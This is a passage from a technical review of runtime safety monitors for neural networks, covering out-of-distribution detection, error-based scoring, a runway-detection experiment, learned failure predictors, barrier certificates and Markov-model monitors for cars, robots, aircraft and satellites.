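A small labelled sample from the deployment site can show that a detector ranks inputs in the wrong order. In Wisell and Sekeh's test on colorectal tissue, 50 labelled images were enough to rule out the four detectors with this problem. Weighting all nine detectors by their results on a labelled sample raised the AUROC of their combined score from 0.686 to 0.787, close to the 0.799 of the best single detector. Wisell and Sekeh also had language models choose which detectors to run on each image. Choosing at random with the same weights worked just as well (0.766, compared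 with 0.763 for the language models), so the improvement came from the labelled sample.

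## Does an input outside the support lead to a wrong output?

An output can be right or wrong whether the input lies inside or outside the support. The table gives an example of each combination for networks that sort CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes.

| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the support | An ordinary photograph of a truck, labelled "truck" | One of 127 training photographs that a network still misclassified after training |
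| Outside the support | A photograph of a dog, brightened far beyond anything in training but still labelled "dog" | A picture of a dinosaur, which fits none of the ten classes |

The 127 photographs come from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022), which used a network that was trained on 50,000 images and classified 99.7% of them correctly. All 127 are training images, so a support check has no grounds for rejecting them. The paper's brightened images show the opposite problem. At one brightness setting, accuracy dropped by about 13%, but the network still labelled more than 80% of the images correctly. A check that rejected all of these images would discard at least four correct labels for every wrong one.

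Adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters very slightly to make the network fail, are harder to classify as inside or outside the support. Dario and colleagues count them as errors on familiar data, while Guérin and colleagues include them among the unfamiliar inputs in their tests. An ordinary camera would almost never produce the attacker's exact pattern of changes, which supports calling these inputs unfamiliar. But Cheng's robust monitor, which tolerates small changes, would treat many of them as familiar.

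### Scoring monitors by the errors they reject

Guérin and colleagues argue that a runtime monitor exists to stop wrong outputs, and that OOD detection is only a proxy for this. The proxy also requires an arbitrary cutoff, such as the brightness at which a photograph starts to count as OOD. Testers with labelled data can avoid both problems by running the network, marking each output as right or wrong, and counting how many of the wrong outputs the monitor rejects.

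To find out how well out-of-distribution (OOD) detection could serve as a proxy for detecting errors, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector, which is easy in a test because the tester knows where each image came from. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones and used two network designs, giving 54 scenarios. A third of the unfamiliar datasets contained new classes, a third brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and a third adversarial images. With new classes, the perfect detector caught less than 93% of the network's errors in the median scenario. It did worse on the other two kinds, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

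A short calculation shows where these misses come from. Let π be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, and let e_in and e_out be the network's error rates on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The perfect detector rejects every unfamiliar input and nothing else, so

share of errors caught = π·e_out / (π·e_out + (1 − π)·e_in)

share of alarms raised on wrong outputs = e_out

If half the inputs show new classes, on which the network is always wrong (e_out = 100%), and the network is wrong on 5% of familiar inputs, the detector catches 95% of the errors. If only 1% of inputs show new classes, it catches 17%. Benchmarks with many unfamiliar images therefore make the proxy look better than it would in a system that rarely receives unfamiliar inputs. In such a system, most errors may occur on familiar inputs, and even a perfect support check can't detect those.

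Among six monitors, the box monitor caught the largest share of errors, but it didn't stand out when Guérin and colleagues scored the same monitors on detecting unfamiliar inputs instead. In their tests, building the boxes only from correctly classified training images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% and barely changed the share of alarms that were justified.

Monitors can perform poorly even when they are scored by the network errors they catch. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues (2021) tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than a random one. Hashemi and colleagues' clustered Gaussian monitor did better on traffic signs, catching about half of the network's mistakes on familiar images, compared with about a fifth on CIFAR-10. Hashemi and colleagues agree that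 errors are the proper target, but call OOD detection a "valuable proxy".

The term "model scope" has since gained a second meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines an input as out of scope if the network's internal representation lacks the features its output is known to rely on. By this definition, the output for an out-of-scope input can still be correct by luck. While the system runs, a monitor can check whether the features are present, but not whether the output is correct.

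### Uncertainty and distance are not unfamiliarity

Guérin and colleagues object to the goal of OOD detection. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, accept the goal but argue that the usual scores don't measure the probability that an input came from a different source. A distance score measures how far an input's activations are from those of the training data, and a confidence score measures how strongly the network's output favors one familiar class over the others.

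In one test, a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The activations for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because nothing in the training task required the network to tell the two apart. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs, barely better than guessing. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

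A network can also have low confidence on familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label would be correct. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to distinguish these photographs from images of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6.

For larger networks, they trained a linear classifier on activations labelled as familiar or unfamiliar, much as Yu and colleagues did for materials. They describe its remaining error as irreducible for any check based on those activations. That claim seems too strong, since a nonlinear check might find differences that a linear one misses. But the error suggests that part of the problem lies in what the network has learned, and that a better formula for the score won't solve that part.

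They also tested the usual remedies:

| Remedy | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combine distance and confidence | ImageNet networks and three unfamiliar datasets | Some networks got better at detecting textures, with no consistent gain on the other datasets |
| Train the network to be unsure about sample outliers | A CIFAR-10 network | Detection of most new classes improved, but accuracy on familiar objects in altered images fell by over 10% |
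| Estimate uncertainty about the network's weights | A three-class network with growing amounts of training data | Detection got worse with more data, because the uncertainty shrank |
| Add an "other" class | Keyboards and porcupines as familiar classes, cups and skyscrapers as "other" | The network recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice |
| Use larger networks and more data | 12 networks, the largest trained on internet-scale data | Errors fell, but the linear classifier's error on near classes stayed above 5% |
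| Model the density of familiar data | Several kinds of generative model | A better fit to familiar data did not reliably improve detection |

The results for scale are more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. With the largest logit as the score and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, a small network also accepted 84.6% of images from a dataset of unfamiliar images that resemble the familiar ones, while the largest network accepted 44.8%. Part of such gains may come from pretraining on images that resemble the "unfamiliar" classes, as Li and colleagues point out for some of their networks.

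Their objection to density models follows from Bayes' theorem. If p is the density of familiar inputs and q the density of unfamiliar ones, then

odds that x is unfamiliar = π/(1 − π) × q(x)/p(x)

A density model estimates p, the distribution of familiar inputs, and provides no information about q, the distribution of unfamiliar ones. In one example, familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data ranks inputs by their distance from 0, for an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, with its centre far to the left, ranks them by how far right they lie and reaches 0.921. But if the unfamiliar inputs were centred on −2, the wrong model's AUROC would be 0.079. Choosing a wrong model that does better therefore requires knowing where the unfamiliar inputs are. Detection fails in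 the learnability theorems because the same information is missing.

A score that measures the wrong quantity can still be useful if it happens to correlate with the right one, as the good results on far datasets show. Li and colleagues call the whole approach misspecified, which explains its failures but doesn't predict how often they will occur.

### Where the two criticisms disagree

The same alarm can be false under one criticism and successful under the other. Suppose a familiar photograph shows both a desk and a lamp, and the network gives it a wrong label with low confidence. Li and colleagues would call an alarm here false because the photograph is familiar, while Guérin and colleagues would call it a success because the label is wrong.

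A network that generalises can give a correct output for an input outside its support. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained on Multi-NLI, a collection of sentence pairs, to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first. They used SNLI, whose sentences all come from image captions, as the unfamiliar data. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs also accepted about 95% of SNLI pairs, which is no better than guessing. But SNLI uses the same task, so the model may have answered many of these pairs correctly. Under error-based scoring, accepting those answers would be right.

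So low confidence may be a reasonable sign of error even though it is a poor sign of unfamiliarity. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) scored the detection of errors and unfamiliar inputs together. A system had to accept correct answers on familiar images and reject everything else. The score was the share of accepted inputs that were failures, averaged over different levels of strictness. For an ImageNet network tested with datasets far from its training data, the maximum softmax probability alone gave 9.8%, and adding a Mahalanobis score with its own threshold reduced this to 7.7%. With datasets nearer the training data, the same addition only reduced it from 24.1% to 22.6%. These figures are optimistic because the method picks the best pair of thresholds using the test labels. The paper also counts every accepted unfamiliar input as a failure, which is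 fair for new classes but would penalise a network for accepting foggy images that it classifies correctly.

### The case for checking familiarity anyway

The best defence of a support check is that it is a precaution. Testers can measure a network's error rate on familiar data and expect a similar rate on new inputs from the same source. They have no such evidence for inputs that nobody anticipated. The network will get some of these right, but the operator cannot tell which. A perfect check would reject them all, restricting the system to the kinds of input it has been tested on. Error-based scoring cannot replace this precaution because it requires the right answers, which testers have only for inputs they have already collected.

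We can estimate what the precaution is worth. If e is the error rate on familiar inputs and m is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the check misses, then in the worst case, where every output on an unfamiliar input is wrong,

share of inputs that are wrong and accepted ≤ (1 − π)·e + π·m

Suppose 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the network is wrong on 2% of familiar inputs, and the check misses 30% of unfamiliar ones. Then at most 2.28% of inputs pass the check and get a wrong output, compared with a limit of 2.98% without the check. Most of the 2.28% comes from errors on familiar inputs. If 20% of inputs were unfamiliar, the check would lower the limit from 21.6% to 7.6%.

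This answers Guérin and colleagues better than it answers Li and colleagues. It justifies rejecting unfamiliar inputs if the check can recognise them. Tests give m only for the kinds of unfamiliar input they include. The error rate on familiar inputs also holds only if each kind arrives about as often as it did in testing.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Precaution has a price, because the system loses every correct output that the monitor rejects. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures that show the benefit and the price together. In the simplest version, each output is either right or wrong, and all errors matter equally:

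- Safety gain is the share of all inputs that are wrong and rejected.
- Residual hazard is the share that are wrong and accepted.
- Availability cost is the share that are right but rejected.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the network's error rate without a monitor. Other researchers have adopted the measures. For example, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them to evaluate a monitor.

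The full version replaces these shares with consequences, measured as the safety and progress of the system after each output, and this can change the results greatly. In 53 driving simulations with problems such as smoke, rain and faulty pixels, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and a monitor could trigger an emergency stop. Scored image by image, the monitor had a safety gain of 18.7%, a residual hazard of 6.0% and an availability cost of 6.5%. Scored by accidents, its safety gain and residual hazard were both 7.5%, which corresponds to preventing four of eight accidents. The availability cost was 80%, because any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run.

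False alarms can also be dangerous. In a test with drones that had to make an emergency landing, the drone would open a parachute wherever it was if the monitor rejected every proposed landing site. The safety gain was 80.5% when scored by individual sites but 10.8% when scored by where the drone would land, because rejecting a good site sometimes led to a worse one.

### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used the simple, image-by-image version to test the three monitors in their runway system. The monitored network was a small version of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, which they trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. The nominal test set (without added corruption) had 2,212 synthetic images, each showing one of 79 other runways. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway or marked one where there was none. The matching rule was strict: the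 area shared by the predicted and true boxes had to be at least 70% of the area they covered together.

The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The paper also reports that the network found 78.1% of the runways, which would imply errors on at least 21.9%, so the two figures may come from slightly different settings. The first three columns of numbers are the published results. The last two are calculated from those results and give the error rate among the images that the monitors accepted, and the residual hazard if the system rejected the same number of images at random.

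| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images | Hazard with random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% | 16.1% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% | 16.3% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% | 13.2% |
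| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% | 14.6% |
| OOD and out-of-model-scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% | 14.7% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% | 12.0% |

Using all three monitors together reduces the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%, but they reject 40.8% of all images. Among the images they accept, the error rate falls only from 20.2% to about 17.7%. Rejecting the same share at random would reduce the residual hazard to about 12.0%, so most of the reduction comes from using the network less often.

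The network was wrong on about 38% of the images that the out-of-model-scope monitor rejected, compared with 22% for the ODD monitor and 21% for the OOD monitor. The last two figures are close enough to the overall error rate of 20.2% that chance could explain the difference. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two lowered the residual hazard from 12.7% to 10.5%, but barely changed the error rate among accepted images.

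Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain is close to the sum of the individual gains. This is weak evidence, since three monitors that rejected images randomly and independently, at the same individual rates, would have a combined safety gain of about 8.6%, not far below the measured 9.7%. Near-additive gains show that the monitors reject different images, but they could do that without being good at finding errors.

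The comparison with random rejection is somewhat unfair to the ODD monitor, because the system isn't supposed to operate outside the landing cone and losing a correct output there may not matter in service. The same argument can't be made for the OOD monitor, which also rejected about 18% of the images inside the cone, far more than the roughly 4% expected for familiar images. Its limits were probably too narrow for new runways, since the training images showed only 22 runways and images of the same runway are very similar.

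In a second experiment, they altered the same 2,212 images with five kinds of corruption at three levels of severity. The aircraft's recorded position didn't change, so the ODD monitor could not detect the corruption. The table gives some of the results for the other two monitors, each used alone. The shares of rejected images are again calculated here by adding safety gain and availability cost.

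| Corruption | Images with errors | Rejected by OOD monitor | Residual hazard with OOD monitor | Rejected by out-of-model-scope monitor | Residual hazard with out-of-model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild brightness change | 28.1% | 81.0% | 4.3% | 15.1% | 21.5% |
| Mild fog | 24.2% | 40.0% | 15.3% | 12.6% | 19.2% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 19.4% | 32.7% | 17.0% | 32.6% |
| Mild Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 99.8% | 0.0% | 15.3% | 28.0% |
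| Strong Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 100% | 0.0% | 13.2% | 76.9% |

Under mild Gaussian noise, the OOD monitor has a residual hazard of zero because it rejects almost every image, including the 68% the network got right. A monitor that rejected every image would also have a residual hazard of zero. Dario and colleagues defend this caution by arguing that such corruption is rare. Their argument is reasonable if the noise comes from a failing camera, since a pilot wouldn't want to rely on a detector that is wrong on a third of its images.

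The precaution fails when a corruption leaves the four image properties within their usual limits. Medium frosted blur almost doubled the network's error rate, from 20.2% to 38.6%, but the OOD monitor rejected about as many images as it did without corruption.

The out-of-model-scope monitor had the opposite problem with noise. Under strong noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of all images but on only about 36% of those the monitor rejected, so the monitor did much worse than random rejection. Its design may explain this. The monitor checks the activations behind each box the network draws around a runway, so if the network misses the runway and draws no box, the monitor has nothing to check and accepts the image.

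## How is a neural network trained to monitor another system?

A support check can be built from familiar data alone, but a monitor that predicts failures also needs examples of failure or a way to calculate which situations lead to one. Researchers have built such monitors for cars, robot arms, landing aircraft and satellites, mostly in simulation. They train the network in the ordinary way to predict, from what is observable at one moment, whether the system will break a safety rule soon afterwards. Most of the difficulty is in getting the right answers to train on.

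### When a written rule is not enough

The factory robot with the laser needed no network, because its monitor only had to compare two distances. With more quantities, an exact check can become too slow. Testing a safety condition at 100 values of each quantity means 10,000 combinations for a car's speed and its distance from an obstacle, but a trillion for a satellite's three position coordinates and three velocities. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) describe a simulated satellite whose controller acts every 0.1 seconds. A complete check of one small network, with eight layers of 16 units, had not finished after two hours.

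In other systems, the rule is simple but the monitor lacks the true values needed to apply it. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) describes an aircraft that must keep a minimum distance from vehicles on the runway. The monitor could check the distance by subtraction if it had the vehicles' true positions, but it receives only estimates from camera images, and these can be wrong.

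Sometimes nobody knows a rule for predicting a failure. Engineers can recognise that a robot arm has dropped a bottle, but they can't list the movements that lead to the drop a few seconds later.

### From runs to an alarm

The designer starts by defining the violation and the warning time that the fallback needs. A car travelling at 20 metres per second on the dry road of the earlier example takes about 2.9 seconds to stop, so a warning one second before a collision is too late. If H is the warning time in steps, the label at step t is

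y(t) = 1 if a violation occurs in steps t + 1 to t + H, and 0 otherwise

With ten readings a second, H = 30 covers three seconds. In a run that ends in a collision at step 100, steps 70 to 99 have the label 1 and all earlier steps have the label 0. A larger H leaves more time to react, but the network has to predict a less certain future, which tends to cause more false alarms.

Failures are usually rare. If 10 of 1,000 runs end in a collision and each run lasts about 200 steps, only about 300 of 200,000 labels are 1. A network that never raises an alarm would then be right at 99.85% of steps. Designers therefore give the rare label more weight in training or collect more examples of failures. Some runs have no usable label because, for example, a safety driver took over and nobody knows whether the car would have crashed.

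The designer uses a calibration set to choose the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. Each run counts as one data point, because successive steps within a run resemble each other. For example, the designer can record the highest score in each of 99 safe runs and set the threshold at the fifth-highest of these values. By the conformal argument described earlier, at most 5% of new safe runs should then cause a false alarm, provided they come from the same source as the calibration runs.

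Testers then count misses and false alarms by run, and measure the lead time between alarm and violation. An average can hide late alarms, because lead times of ten seconds in one run and zero in another average five seconds. An alarm that leaves the fallback too little time to act should count as a miss.

### Labels from a model of the system

Reachability analysis calculates whether a system can reach an unsafe state within a given time. For the car on the dry road, the calculation takes one line. If its speed is v and a stationary obstacle is at distance d, the car hits the obstacle if

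v² / 14 > d

A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second can stop before hitting an obstacle 35 metres away, but not one 25 metres away. A designer could use the stopping-distance formula to label a million such pairs of speed and distance without any crashes. This formula doesn't need a network, but the same procedure works when each label takes a long calculation. The designer does the calculations in advance, and the network learns to reproduce their answers quickly.

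*Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) describes neural predictive monitoring, in which a network predicts whether a reachability property holds and conformal prediction adds a statistical guarantee. The designer can choose which states to label, so unsafe states can make up half of the training data even if real runs seldom reach them. The network's mistakes will mostly lie near the boundary between the two answers, where the designer can add more examples.

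However, these labels are only as accurate as the model used to compute them. The car on ice needed 64 metres to stop from 10 metres per second, so it would need about 256 metres from 20 metres per second. At that higher speed, the formula would label every distance between 29 and 256 metres as safe, although the car would crash. A test set labelled with the same formula would not reveal the mistake.

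### Labels from degraded images

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, made the monitored network fail on purpose. The network read German speed-limit signs and was right on 98% of 4,110 test images. They added haze and blur to these images, each at five levels including none. This made 25 versions of the collection, with 102,750 images in total. Haze of strength ε mixes each pixel x with a fixed colour C:

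x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

They ran the sign reader on each version and gave all the images in a version the same label, based on the reader's accuracy on that version. Above 70%, the car may drive normally. Between 40% and 70% it must limit its speed, and below 40% it must stop or hand over to a human. Of the 25 versions, 15 fell into the first group, 7 into the second and 3 into the third. A second network then learned to predict the label from a single image, and it was right on 92% of test images.

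A monitor that always answered "drive normally" would have been right on 60% of the test images. The 92% also came from an easy test. Vardal and colleagues mixed the images before dividing them into training and test sets, so the same photograph could be in the training set with light haze and in the test set with heavy haze. Every test image had one of the 25 combinations of haze and blur used in training. The result therefore shows that a network can recognise known levels of haze and blur. It doesn't cover uneven conditions, such as rain on half of the lens, which Vardal and colleagues plan to study.

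Labelling whole versions also limits what the monitor can do. If the sign reader is right on 75% of a version's images, every image in that version gets the label "drive normally", including the quarter that it misreads. The monitor estimates how bad the conditions are, which is useful for deciding whether to slow down in fog, but it has no training signal for picking out a particular misread sign.

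The 70% and 40% thresholds are choices too. Stricter ones would cause more warnings, and Vardal and colleagues caution that operators may switch off a monitor that raises too many. They suggest requiring several high-risk images before a warning, but each additional image shortens the warning time.

### Labels from recorded runs

Recorded runs need neither a model of the system nor a guess about what might degrade its inputs. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, collected them from agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Their monitor learned from three simulated tasks:

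| Task | What counted as unsafe | Recorded runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a moving cart | The cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre | 2,200 | 215 |
| Drive a weak car out of a valley | The car crosses the left edge | 2,200 | 279 |
| Drive on a three-lane highway | The car hits another vehicle | 4,000 | 222 |

The monitor uses the agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the future reward from each possible action. It divides each Q-value by a fixed width, rounds up, and groups states that have the same rounded values. With a width of 0.11, for example, Q-values of 1.00 and 1.05 both become 10, while 1.15 becomes 11. In the cart task, this reduced 424,962 distinct states to 1,659 groups. At each step, the monitor receives an unordered list of the groups visited so far in the run.

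A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, turns this list into a probability. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose it over a neural network because it needs little computing power and could run on a small drone. They report that it predicted violations accurately about halfway through a run, with few false alarms.

To choose the moment of the alarm, they calculate an interval around the average vote:

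average ± 1.96 · σ / √m

Here σ is the standard deviation of the trees' predictions and m is the number of trees. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the interval passes a threshold, which gives earlier alarms than using the average alone. But the interval measures only how precisely the trees' average is known, so a narrow interval is weak evidence that the prediction is right. If σ is 0.4, the interval extends 0.08 to either side with 100 trees and 0.008 with 10,000, even if the designer has recorded no more failures.

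The agent may also enter a group that never appeared in the recorded runs. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the agent when this happens, but chose to ignore the new group because such groups were few in their tests and the predictions were still correct. Ignoring new groups is riskier after deployment, because a run through entirely unfamiliar states would give the monitor an empty list. Checking for new groups is a simple support check and would take almost no extra work here.

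Some detectors do not need recorded failures. Cao and colleagues describe one by Rao and colleagues for vision-language-action policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The detector adds up evidence of trouble over time, and its designers set the threshold using successful runs. These runs can limit only the false-alarm rate, as is also true of familiar data in a support check.

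### Predicting the violation when inputs are unfamiliar

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, argue that a monitor should predict violations directly, because an unfamiliar input need not cause one. They tested this on a cart with a pole, steered by a network with one hidden layer of 64 units. The system is safe if the pole's angle θ stays below 12 degrees and the cart's position x stays within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. The safety margin, or robustness value, is

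ρ = the smallest value of min(12 − |θ|, 2.4 − |x|) over the 20 steps

A positive ρ means the rule holds throughout. Lin and colleagues changed the gravity, the pole's length and its mass, and simulated 100 runs for each setting. The runs quickly became very unlikely under the training distribution, but the margin stayed high for many settings, so a support check would have stopped many safe runs. On average, the controller performed well despite changes in the pole's mass, but did worse under stronger gravity and with poles in a certain range of lengths.

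Their own monitor predicts the margin. A network takes the last five states and predicts the next five, and the monitor calculates the margin ρ̂ from this prediction. It raises an alarm if ρ̂ is smaller than an allowance C for prediction error. Five steps later the true margin ρ is known, and the monitor adds the error ρ̂ − ρ to its records. It sets C so that a share δₜ of the recorded errors is larger, and adjusts that share after each step:

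δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here eₜ is 1 if the latest error was larger than C and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues set the target δ to 0.1 and the step size γ to 0.005. Each error larger than C lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which makes the monitor more cautious, and each step without such an error raises δₜ by 0.0005.

This method, called adaptive conformal prediction, has a guarantee that requires no assumption about the inputs. Over T steps, the average share of errors beyond the allowance is at most

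0.1 + 21/T

This guarantee offers limited reassurance, because the allowance could fail at every step that matters before a crash without violating it. In a run of 200 steps, the allowance can fail at up to 20.5% of them, or 41 steps, and the monitor looks only five steps ahead.

Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated cars. One was a model car in a hallway, steered by a network that received 21 distance readings from a laser scanner, and its unfamiliar conditions were missing or noisy readings. The other was a race car trained with one other vehicle on the track and tested with up to five. With five readings missing, alarms based on the predicted margin alone caught 48% of the model car's violations, and adding a fixed conformal allowance raised this to 56%. They report that their full monitor did better than these alternatives in nearly all settings. The full monitor can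 warn at most five steps ahead.

The full monitor also retrains its predictor on cases with large errors, because the allowance would otherwise grow until it caused many false alarms. For missing readings, this retraining weighted runs with a crash four times as heavily as safe runs. But Lin and colleagues retrained on data from each unfamiliar condition, so their results are for a monitor that had already learned from that condition. In the first minutes of a new condition, the monitor would have to rely on the allowance alone.

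They also assume that the monitor knows the positions of the car and all obstacles exactly. In a real car, another network might have to estimate these positions from the same faulty scanner.

### Certificates that a separate procedure checks

In the methods so far, the designer has to trust the network's prediction. A learned certificate is a network whose output has to meet conditions that imply safety, and a separate procedure can check them. The network computes a number B for each state of the system. In the version that Henzinger and colleagues use for the satellite, B must meet these conditions:

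- B is zero or positive in every starting state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is zero, the system's motion doesn't reduce it.

A system that meets them can never become unsafe, because B would first have to fall through zero. For the braking car, a suitable function is

B = d − v² / 14

B is the distance that would remain after a full stop. If the car brakes fully when B is zero, d and v²/14 shrink at the same rate and B stays at zero. On the icy road, v²/14 shrinks much more slowly than d. At 20 metres per second, B falls by about 18 metres every second, so the third condition fails.

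For more complicated systems, nobody can write B down, so a network learns it, often together with the controller. The learned function may violate a condition at some state. Checking every state took 50 seconds for a satellite certificate with two layers of eight units and 253 seconds for one with four layers of eight units. The check of a certificate with eight layers of 16 units was still running after two hours.

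The runtime version checks only the states that the satellite could reach soon. It uses the current state and the limits on thrust to calculate a region certain to contain the satellite's path over a chosen lookahead time. If this region contains no unsafe state, the check is complete. Otherwise, the procedure searches between the current state and the unsafe one for a point where B is zero.

The procedure then uses on/off patterns, like those in Cheng and colleagues' monitor. Among states with the same pattern, a ReLU network is a linear function, so the conditions become linear inequalities that a computer can solve quickly. The procedure checks the states that share the pattern at that point, then moves on to patterns that differ in one unit.

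This took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, for lookaheads of up to 20 seconds. For one 16-layer certificate that had already failed the complete check, the monitor found a broken condition in 5 of 323 runs with a lookahead of 4 seconds, and in 181 runs with a lookahead of 20 seconds. A faulty certificate can therefore be valid along most short paths. With a long lookahead, some warnings may concern states that the satellite could reach but never does.

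The monitor's guarantee holds only if every check finishes before the next observation, and an average time doesn't establish this. Checks take longest near the boundary where B is zero, because more patterns meet the region there, and a late warning is also most dangerous there. The procedure doesn't need access to the controller, but it relies on the satellite's equations of motion. If those equations are wrong, the proof may not apply to the real satellite.

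### Testing a certificate without equations

Cao and colleagues' betting test needs no equations, because it uses only the observed changes in B. They reverse the sign, so B should not rise on average, and they require B to be at least 1 outside the safe region. If the certificate is valid, a starting value of 0.02 means the system has at most a 2% chance of ever leaving the safe region.

The size of each bet depends on recent changes in B. If B has mostly been falling, the test bets nothing, so it keeps its earlier winnings during quiet periods. In one simulated system, the learned certificate was wrong from the start and 42.9% of runs left the safe region. Stopping each run at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%. In another system, noise made the certificate invalid and 47.3% of runs triggered an alarm, although none of them left the safe region.

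They also tried the monitor on a pretrained vision-language-action policy that controlled a robot arm in three tasks: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and placing a wine bottle on a rack. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the movement commands or pushing the hand with a constant force, across 180 runs. An alarm stopped the arm and locked its brakes. The table compares three alarm rules. The second column gives the amount the bets must reach, starting from 1 unit. The false-alarm limits assume the certificate is valid.

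| Alarm rule | Amount needed for an alarm | Limit on runs with a false alarm | Faulty runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 83 of 180 |
| Patient | Falls from 546 to 10 during the run | 10% | 65 of 180 |
| Constant | 10 throughout | 10% | 40 of 180 |
| Impatient | Rises from 3.7 to 10 during the run | 27% | 19 of 180 |

The impatient rule prevented the most exits but has a weaker guarantee. It raised no alarms in runs without a fault. It raised an alarm in 137 of the 180 faulty runs, and at least 54 of those runs would have stayed inside the workspace anyway. Stopping runs early prevented few completions, because the faults had already ruined the task in most of them. The arm completed the task in 12 of the faulty runs without a monitor and in 10 with the impatient rule.

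Most of the remaining exits were fast. In some combinations of task and fault, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the betting test had accumulated enough evidence to trigger an alarm. Evaluating the certificate and updating the test took 0.43 milliseconds per step, so computing time was not the obstacle. A direct limit on the arm's speed or position might catch such failures sooner.

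### Learned Markov models

Skurka and colleagues instead learn a hidden Markov model for the aircraft on its landing path. The model consists of a list of states, the probability of moving from each state to another, and the probability of each observation in each state. The monitor uses the observations so far to calculate the chance of a collision within a fixed number of steps. Because the true state is hidden, the calculation accounts for every state that could have produced the observations.

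The difficulty is that some states hardly ever occur in the recorded runs. The method therefore learns an interval for each probability. When new data arrive, it updates both ends of the interval with the formula

new limit = (n × old limit + k) / (n + N)

where N is the number of new visits to a state, k is the number of those visits after which the event in question followed, and n is the weight given to the old limit. Suppose the interval for a collision starts at 1% to 99%, with n = 10. After 100 visits and 5 collisions, it is 4.6% to 13.5%. After a single visit without a collision, it is still 0.9% to 90%, whereas a plain frequency count would put the risk at 0%. The monitor uses the highest risk that the intervals allow. To narrow them, the method collects more runs near situations where the lowest and highest risk estimates are far apart.

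In a simulation where one robot had to avoid another, a Markov model with plain frequencies underestimated the risk in almost half of the test sequences, while the interval model almost never did. Skurka and colleagues also compared the interval model with a simple regression and a neural monitor that used conformal prediction. The table gives the times for a larger version of the robot simulation, with 2,161 states.

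| Monitor | Training time | Time per risk estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Interval Markov model | 110 seconds | 20 milliseconds |
| Markov model with plain frequencies | 9 seconds | 1.8 milliseconds |
| Regression | 10 seconds | 0.003 milliseconds |
| Neural monitor with conformal prediction | 345 seconds, on a graphics processor | 1.6 milliseconds |

The neural monitor was much less accurate than the interval model. This is limited evidence against neural monitors in general, since the one tested was designed for systems without randomness, as Skurka and colleagues point out. The Markov models also had an advantage, because the researchers gave them the relevant variables and the possible transitions. When the researchers withheld some variables in a simulated board game, the interval model sometimes underestimated the risk as well.

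Markov models are also limited by the number of states. On an airport simulation with 10,760 states, every method's estimates were far from the best achievable ones, and a version with 21,520 states did not finish within 12 hours. A Markov model therefore suits systems whose states engineers can list. Such a list is impractical for a monitor that works directly on camera images, so a neural network remains the more obvious choice there.

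### How little ten failures reveal

All these monitors need failures for testing, even those that need none for training. Suppose a team records 1,000 runs, of which 10 end in a failure, and the monitor raises an alarm in time in all 10. The observed miss rate is zero. But a monitor that misses a share u of failures would still catch ten independent ones with probability

(1 − u)¹⁰

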